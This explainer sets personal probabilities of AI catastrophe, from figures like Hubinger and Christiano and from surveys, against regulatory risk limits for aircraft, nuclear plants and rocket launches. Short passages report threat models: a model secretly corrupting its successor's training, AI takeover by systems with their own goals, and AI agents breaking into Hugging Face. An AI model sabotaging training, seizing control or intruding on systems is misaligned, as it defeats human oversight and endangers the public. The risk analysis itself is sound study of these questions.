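# Personal probabilities of AI catastrophe and acceptable-risk limits for single AI deployments

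## Two different numbers for AI risk

Two kinds of number describe how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) might be. One is a person's own probability that AI from any developer will cause a catastrophe. The other concerns a single system in use. Its developer estimates the harm it could do, and a company or regulator may set a limit on acceptable risk. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have set such limits for decades.

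Both kinds of number came up in the same exchange in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, after three years of work there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He replied to Coxon on X on 9 September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both men's posts.

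Hubinger then qualified his answer in a further post, writing that he thought the risk from present models was low and citing Anthropic's latest risk report for the same view (Fox LA, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). In that report, published a few weeks earlier, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment of its own models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

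Many readers took away only the first number. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic over "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, and remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the talk about AI risk could be marketing ahead of the two companies' stock market debuts, GDN Online reported.

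As Hubinger put them, "above 10%" and "low" do not contradict each other. The chance that today's models kill everyone is one part of the chance that any AI does so in the next ten years, so it can be much smaller. Hubinger wrote that his worry was about systems that do not exist yet. He was also familiar with his employer's ratings, having been one of two internal reviewers of an earlier trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). That report put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible".

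The two numbers therefore do not directly contradict each other. Working out how they relate to each other, and how either relates to the limit for an aircraft, requires some care with the terms.

### Probability, risk and catastrophe

A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of trials in which something happens, such as the share of flights that end in an accident. A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim should consider odds of nine to one against it fair. Anyone can check a forecaster's credences against the record if she has given many of them. About one in ten of the events to which she gave 10% should have happened. A forecast of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to do the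 checking, so Hubinger's figure can only be a credence.

For a fleet that has flown long enough, aviation risk figures are observed frequencies. A new type of aircraft has no service record, so engineers predict a frequency from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures could combine. These predictions also involve judgement, but they draw on far more data than estimates of AI risk do.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

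expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Hubinger gave only a likelihood, since the event he named already fixes the severity. Anthropic rated something closer to expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gives the company's formula as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to stop. He accepts the formula as accounting but doubts its use, because he does not know how anyone would add up the harm from individual computations. Anthropic expressed the result as "low" rather than as a number, so nobody can calculate the difference or ratio between it and Hubinger's 10%.

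"Catastrophe" can mean harms of very different sizes. In aircraft certification, a catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, so the deaths are normally limited to the people on board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary company rules, applies "catastrophic risk" only to the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, including threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds, for novel biological and chemical weapons, uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark. A disaster on that scale would be a catastrophe by Anthropic's usage but would fall very far short of extinction.

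A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Deployment means putting one AI system into use, whether for the public or only inside a company. Model 2, which Anthropic's August rating covered, was deployed because the company's staff used it heavily, even though Anthropic had no plans to release it. Misalignment, in the definition that thezvi quotes from Anthropic, is a property of what a model computes in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic has set for the model. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

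### Six questions for any risk number

A percentage or a rating means little unless its user knows what event it concerns, what would cause that event, what exposure unit and period it covers, what conditions it assumes, and who judged it, when, and on what evidence. The exposure unit is the thing that the risk attaches to, such as a flight hour or a deployment.

The table gives the answers for Hubinger's forecast, Anthropic's rating, and the limit that American and European regulators apply to the systems of large passenger aircraft.

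| Question | Hubinger's forecast | Anthropic's misalignment rating | Aviation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Above 10% | "Low" | About one in a billion, or less |
| What event? | The death of all humans | Catastrophic harm, including acts that make a later catastrophe likelier | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing |
| Caused by what? | AI, from any developer | Misalignment in Anthropic's own present models | One specified failure condition in the aircraft's systems |
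| Per what exposure unit? | The whole world, once | The models under review, taken together | One flight hour |
| Over what period? | Ten years, to about September 2036 | The use of models that existed on 15 July 2026 | An average over the operating life of all aircraft of the type |
| On what conditions? | None stated | Anthropic's actual safeguards and monitoring | An approved design, with the prescribed maintenance and operation |
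| Judged when, on what evidence? | September 2026, personal judgement | August 2026, tests, monitoring and written argument | Before certification, failure analysis and testing |

The only overlap among the three columns is that Hubinger and Anthropic both made judgements about AI, within weeks of each other. Hubinger's figure and Anthropic's rating are estimates of actual risk, while the aviation figure is an upper limit. The maker of an aircraft estimates its risk, and the regulator checks whether that estimate is under the limit.

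Forecasts of AI catastrophe can refer to different events. Hubinger's was about the death of all humans, which leaves out other disasters that people may have in mind when they give a probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much besides extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, and said that "most people could die" if that happened. Hubinger's forecast would not come true if some people survived.

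The event Anthropic assesses can come much earlier in the chain of events leading to a catastrophe. Under its policy, the concern with misaligned systems is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model could do this kind of harm by secretly corrupting its successor's training, even if nobody was hurt at the time. The line between present and future models is therefore less clear than Hubinger's two posts make it seem, since a present model could do its worst damage through a future one.

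Hubinger said little about causes. His concern was superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how such systems would wipe people out. His first post does not exclude the case of a person using AI to build a weapon, and Axios reports that "doom" often includes it. Anthropic's misalignment rating excludes that case because the company assesses biological and chemical weapons separately. The aviation limit covers the narrowest range of causes of the three. It applies to each failure condition separately and does not cover a bomb in the hold.

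In conversation, people easily lose track of the exposure and time period a probability covers. Hubinger opened his reply with "Jacob is correct here", but Coxon's "end of the decade" was only three or four years off, while Hubinger's own window runs to 2036. Coxon also gave no probability; he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone. The aircraft comparison in Axios has a similar slip. In it, an imagined head of safety at Boeing announces, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The passenger is exposed to one flight in an existing plane, but the announcement concerns planes that Boeing has not yet built.

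An estimate can also gain a condition unnoticed when someone repeats it. Hubinger attached no condition to his 10%, but the summary of Maxwell's article describes it as the chance "without proper safeguards", which would be a different number. For illustration, if the world had an even chance of putting proper safeguards in place and these would remove the danger completely, an overall probability of 10% would mean 20% without them. Anthropic's rating is conditional from the start, because it describes particular models under the controls that the company actually had.

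The two numbers also rest on different evidence. Hubinger offered a personal view. Financial Express stressed that it was not an official Anthropic forecast and had no hard data behind it, which is fair, though nobody could have hard data on an unprecedented event. Anthropic had tests and monitoring records for its models, but it raised its risk rating mainly to allow for lower confidence in its own reasoning, rather than in response to a measured increase in danger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the rise to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low".

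Outsiders could only partly check the reasoning. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse to certify the aircraft.

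## What a personal probability of AI doom states

A person's p(doom) is how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, but the term doesn't specify which catastrophe, by when, or on what assumptions. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore disagree widely about the risk.

Personal probabilities of doom differ most in the event they refer to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives three meanings of "doom": human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's loss of control over society. AI systems could take control and leave most people alive, and people could die out without an AI takeover, for instance in a war with weapons that AI helped to design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" is wider, because it covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If AI systems left people the solar system and kept the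 rest of the reachable universe, many people would be content, but on some readings of Bostrom this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks this outcome likely can consistently give 20% for doom in the everyday sense and over 90% for existential catastrophe.

The probability also depends on the period it covers. A sceptic about today's language models may think that they will never reach human-level ability, but that any system that did would be very hard to control. Her probability of catastrophe by 2030 would be close to zero, while her probability by 2100 might be high. With no end date, it would be at least as high as the 2100 figure.

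Some people give the chance of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, and others give the chance overall. If superintelligence is the only route to disaster, the two are related by

P(disaster) = P(superintelligence) × P(disaster | superintelligence)

where the last term means the probability of disaster given that superintelligence exists. A person who gives superintelligence a 25% chance, and disaster a 40% chance if it comes, has an overall credence of 10%. So does a person who is certain that superintelligence is coming and gives disaster a 10% chance. They would want very different policies.

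These details easily get lost when people repeat a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on long-range risks, wrote in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that Dario Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but his 25% was for things going "really, really badly". Published lists of p(doom)s put such figures side by side. Axios, for example, lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% alongside Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These two clearly disagree, but when figures are closer together, a reader often can't tell whether people disagree or are using different definitions.

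### One person's answers

Paul Christiano has answered more versions of the question than most people. In 2023, when he ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, he published a set of probabilities, which the forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He gave further figures in September and November 2026. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

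| Date | Event | Period or condition | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI systems take over | No date | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
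| November 2026 | AI systems take over | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |

The 2023 totals overlap. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that those AIs build. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks the 46% into the 22% for takeover, the 9% for death from other causes, and 15% for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano could honestly have given his p(doom) that year as 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is a probability of extinction, since by "most humans" he meant more than half.

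He also warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% probability that AI built by humans would ever take over. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September 2026, gave 15% for a loss of control within three years. Loss of control and takeover are roughly the same event, so the 2026 estimate assigns as much risk to three years as the 2023 estimate assigned to the whole future.

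Two months later, Christiano gave no number for the same period. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of his lectures in Toronto, he said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to establish this as a 10% event or a 50% event. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also said that his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen in two months from a half to about two thirds. That increase would explain a more urgent tone, but it doesn't show what "high risk" meant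 as a percentage.

Christiano's coin-flip estimate applied only to the fastest and easiest way of building AI, and he said he hoped the real probability was much lower. In the introduction to the same transcript, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, which is a looser condition. By the end of the same sentence, he talks of driving the risk "down from 50%" without stating a condition.

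### Inside view and all-things-considered

An inside-view estimate is based only on a person's own arguments. An all-things-considered estimate also accounts for the chance that those arguments are wrong and for what other informed people think. Christiano described his September figures as all-things-considered.

A person's inside-view and all-things-considered probabilities can differ greatly. Liam Robins, a student at George Washington University, estimated both in 2025 using a list of eleven claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. The list includes the claims that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence and that a hostile AI would spare people. Shapira argues that anyone who rejects the case for doom has to accept at least one of the eleven. Robins gave each claim a probability, combined them, and got an inside-view p(doom) of about 37.5%. This struck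 him as far too high. He lowered it to an all-things-considered figure of 3.38% because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, expert forecasters gave much lower figures, and AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. In a debate with Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, his figure rose from 3% to 8%.

A year later Robins redid the calculation. His inside view had barely moved, to 42.2%, but his all-things-considered figure was now 17.4%, because he had changed his mind about the discounts. Most earlier prophets of doom, he now thought, had no expertise in what they were warning about, and AI developers had since begun to raise the alarm themselves. He kept only the discount for the superforecasters. By the definition in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), these are people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence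 forecasting tournament, or who have a highly accurate record on a public forecasting site. Robins took their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which was 0.88%, and gave it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

Robins admitted that the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters was largely arbitrary. The 80% weight he had given them a year earlier would have produced about 9%. The method of averaging matters even more. Keeping the 60% weight but averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is also a standard way to combine forecasts, would have produced about 5%. The two inputs also describe different events, since the superforecasters were estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity dies and Robins the chance of doom. An all-things-considered probability is the right kind to act on, but most of Robins's came from his choice of how far to trust other people, which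 the headline figure doesn't show.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys don't depend on one person's judgement, but their results are sensitive to wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be lower. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have doubled the median answer.

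Estimates within a single survey usually vary more than that. Richard Hanania, a political writer, reports a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether discussion narrows disagreement about these risks. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament that rewarded 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for accuracy and for persuading each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1%. Few people changed their minds. In 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from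 an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, LEAP, answered a more precise question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the event as a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. Panel members also answered assuming slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

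The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at the launch in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and returns probabilities with a short rationale. The table compares the AIRO launch figures with the human medians. The two rows for 2022 come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

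| Forecasters | Event, with AI as the cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | – | – | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | – | – | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% | 5% | 10% |
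| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dies | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reruns the models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) every week, so the forecasts change. By 23 September, Tim Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, was reporting AIRO's forecast for 2050 as less than 5%, while its forecast for 2030 was still below 0.5%. The forecasts also differ between models. At launch, those for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

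Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasting systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But the models that the institute tested on conditional questions about a year earlier did much worse. AIRO also relies on conditional questions. Its models multiplied their 2030 forecast by 1.42 when they assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than expected over six months. Nobody has yet shown that these models are good at such questions. They can also find the human forecasts online, so AIRO may not be independent evidence.

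Experts give far higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the collapse of democratic norms or privacy also counted. LEAP's death threshold is about 800 times higher, which probably explains much of the gap between "above 10%" and 0.3%.

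Different definitions don't fully explain why forecasts differ. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of everyone within a decade. This should be less likely than the outcome in the LEAP survey, which is defined far more broadly and covers a much longer period, to 2050. His figure is still at least five times the LEAP experts' 2%. The survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, and the experts might answer differently now, but on the existing figures Hubinger and the median expert disagree.

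### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. When they reissued their essay in October 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

One argument against basing policy on these probabilities is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and a number alone is not a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They could ask the same about a rule against releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people because of a speculative danger. A critic could reply that a government that allows open release is also acting on a judgement about the risk,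 even if it never writes that judgement down. That reply is sound, but it doesn't refute the argument, which holds that coercion needs more justification than leaving people alone.

They then consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. She could argue from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. She could calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. Otherwise she can only use her own judgement, which they consider a guess. They point out that in the 2022 tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts (12%) was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

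Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to a class of comparable events. But Robins's two calculations support the critics, because his results depended largely on which comparison he chose. He first compared AI doom with past prophecies of the end of the world. Later he compared it with warnings by leading experts that their own field might cause extinction, and could think of only one other example, nuclear weapons.

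Defenders of subjective probability say the numbers are judgements but still useful. On the Bayesian view, a one-off event can have a probability just as a coin toss can. Christiano says he uses his figures to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is. Other people can also check someone's beliefs for consistency when they are stated as numbers, which they can't do with a phrase like "a serious risk".

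Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't justify her probability of extinction. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. A good record on elections therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should have been one in a million. The best available reply is to test forecasters on smaller disasters, which AIRO also covers and which, as Harford notes, people can observe. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such tests help only to the extent that skill at forecasting small disasters carries over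 to enormous ones.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the upper end of her range. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the report that maximises her expected score is also her actual credence. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. Her credence should be the average, about 0.34%, which is towards the top of her range because almost all of it comes from the 1% case. Forecasts can also be biased downwards. Robins notes that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal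 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

The essay makes a strong case against treating 10% as a measurement. Its case that the true figure is small is much weaker, because we can't confirm a very low estimate of a rare risk from a record that wouldn't reveal an overestimate.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, also dislikes p(doom), but for different reasons. In 2008 he advised against producing numerical probabilities by non-numerical means. More recently he said that forcing intuitions into probabilities may do violence to a person's own mind. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

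One sympathiser explained the appeal by comparing a credence to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven will assume they agree, though their data may have nothing in common, and they would learn more by comparing the data. Harford retells a similar case from the business writer Kees van der Heijden. Planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask what kind of machine would supply it, so even a perfect forecast would not have prepared them for laptops.

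Critics of Yudkowsky's question replied that it has the same faults as p(doom) and some of its own. It leaves unclear whether the policy is a single government's or a worldwide treaty. There may be no single policy that is both necessary and sufficient. One critic compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. And no policy prevents extinction with certainty, so answering the question still requires choosing an acceptable probability of extinction. One person might accept 10%, and another might insist on 1%.

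Several of these critics agreed that "doom" is hopelessly vague but defended asking a precise question, such as how likely an AI takeover is, given certain facts about the systems and certain precautions. That seems the better fix, because it keeps the number and forces people to discuss causes, which is what Yudkowsky wanted.

### What a rough credence is good for

A rough probability is enough when every plausible value leads to the same choice. One reader of Hanania remarked that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that 10% over a few decades, if anyone could justify it, would make AI risk a top priority for society. Individuals also act on rough estimates. Christiano gave his as part of his reasons for joining OpenAI's board, a decision that didn't require a more precise figure.

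Forecasts can also help to rank policies even when the probabilities may all be too high or too low. In every period LEAP covered, experts thought a catastrophe was several times more likely with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Someone who thinks all their figures are too high could still accept the comparison and conclude that the speed of progress matters.

For a costly measure the level does matter. A measure is worth its cost, counting only the lives at stake, if

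p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk which the measure removes, H the number of deaths, and C the cost, expressed as an equivalent number of lives. Take a catastrophe that kills 800 million people and a measure that removes a tenth of the risk up to 2030. If the measure costs as much as the loss of 10,000 lives, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.0125%. All the forecasts for 2030 in the table pass that test, including the one for slow progress. A measure that costs as much as a million lives, perhaps because it delays new medicines, needs a probability above 1.25%. None of the table's figures for 2030 is that high. Christiano's 15% over three years would be enough even if only one loss of control in ten killed that many people.

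## What an acceptable-risk limit states

A limit on acceptable risk is a rule for making a decision. An operator estimates the risk of something it plans to do and goes ahead only if the estimate is within the limit. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and estimates again, or drops the plan. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold if it is stated as a likelihood and severity of harm.

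An acceptable-risk limit states how much risk is allowed. It can be too strict or too lax, but it doesn't predict anything, so it can't be inaccurate the way a credence can. The US rule for commercial rockets, for example, allows a launch if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 in 10,000. This doesn't mean that one launch in 10,000 will hurt somebody, since most launches may be much safer than that, and a few have flown above the limit with special permission.

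Regulators have three main ways of choosing a limit, according to Koessler and colleagues. They can look at risks people already accept, such as driving, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry, which may be why so many limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Shipping regulators did weigh costs against benefits to some extent, but they took their ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, where they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never shows up in anyone's revenue.

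### One person's risk and many people's

Individual risk is the chance that an activity kills a particular person. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that it normally assesses this risk for a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site. If the risk to the most exposed person is acceptable, so is the individual risk to everyone else.

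Societal risk is the chance that one event kills many people, which a figure for individual risk doesn't measure. Two chemical plants might each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of an explosion that would kill all their neighbours. If one plant has ten neighbours and the other has 10,000, every neighbour faces the same individual risk, but an explosion at the second plant would kill a thousand times as many people. ONR therefore has separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 people or more, at once or eventually. It also uses these targets as a measure of wider "societal concerns", which include evacuations, contaminated land and food bans.

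Engineers plot societal risk on a frequency-fatality curve, or F/N curve, which gives the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve for the second plant would be flat at one in a million per year up to 10,000 deaths, and zero beyond that. A regulator can draw its limit as another line on the same graph, and the plant passes if its whole curve lies below that line. The limit slopes downwards because larger accidents have to be rarer. If it falls by a factor of ten for every tenfold increase in deaths, frequency multiplied by deaths stays the same along the line. A steeper line reflects extra aversion to large accidents.

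Regulators disagree much more about societal risk than about individual risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The loosest figure came from a British criterion for transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest from a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. An annual chance of one in ten million would be acceptable under the British criterion but a hundred times higher than the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable under the Swiss one.

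### As low as reasonably practicable

Many regulators use two limits. In Britain this practice goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, run by Sir Frank Layfield. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the HSE (1988) did so. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes how the limits divide risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

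Koessler and colleagues report that, for a British nuclear plant, the chance of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If the risk is between those limits, the operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. The regulator, ONR, has no formula for "grossly". For high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which came from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry. On that basis, if a measure would reduce risk by an amount worth £10,000, the operator should be willing to pay up to about £100,000 for it.

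Critics find the ALARP test vague and think it leads to too much caution. But the test means operators cannot treat the upper limit as an allowance to use up. An operator whose plant is well below 1 in 10,000 can still be breaking the law if it has turned down a cheap safety measure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals less directly, to help judge whether to impose new requirements on power plants in general. Each goal also applies to a defined area. In the 1983 goals that Koessler and colleagues cite, individual risk concerned people within 1 mile of a plant, and societal risk concerned the population within 50 miles.

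### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour came from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the limit's history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers.

The British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them were due to the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore limited severe accidents caused by systems to one per ten million flight hours. At first, this limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions added together. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, that results from one or more failures.

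Adding up every hazard turned out to be laborious and rather impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

None of the three inputs was precise. The accident rate was a round number, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed 100 failure conditions for convenience. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit would now be one in ten billion.

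The result is a limit on one failure condition, and is a thousand times lower than the accident rate the calculation starts from. The FAA states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, but *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes one in a billion as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

The difference is large over the life of a fleet. Suppose all aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours. A failure condition at the limit would have about a 10% chance of happening in that time, which roughly fits the FAA's description of a catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects in the life of the fleet. But with 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic accidents.

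Meeting the number is also not enough to get an aircraft certified. The FAA normally forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It can reject a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens, but it may accept one up to three times the limit as "on the order of" it. Less serious failures have looser limits: about one in ten million per flight hour for a "hazardous" condition and one in 100,000 for a "major" one.

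The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed by these methods have proved acceptably safe in service, and that record supports the limit better than the original calculation did.

### Three launch limits become one

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches. Until 2016 it had a separate limit for each of three dangers to the public: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast from an explosion. Each limit was 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's regulation *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches for all three dangers combined.

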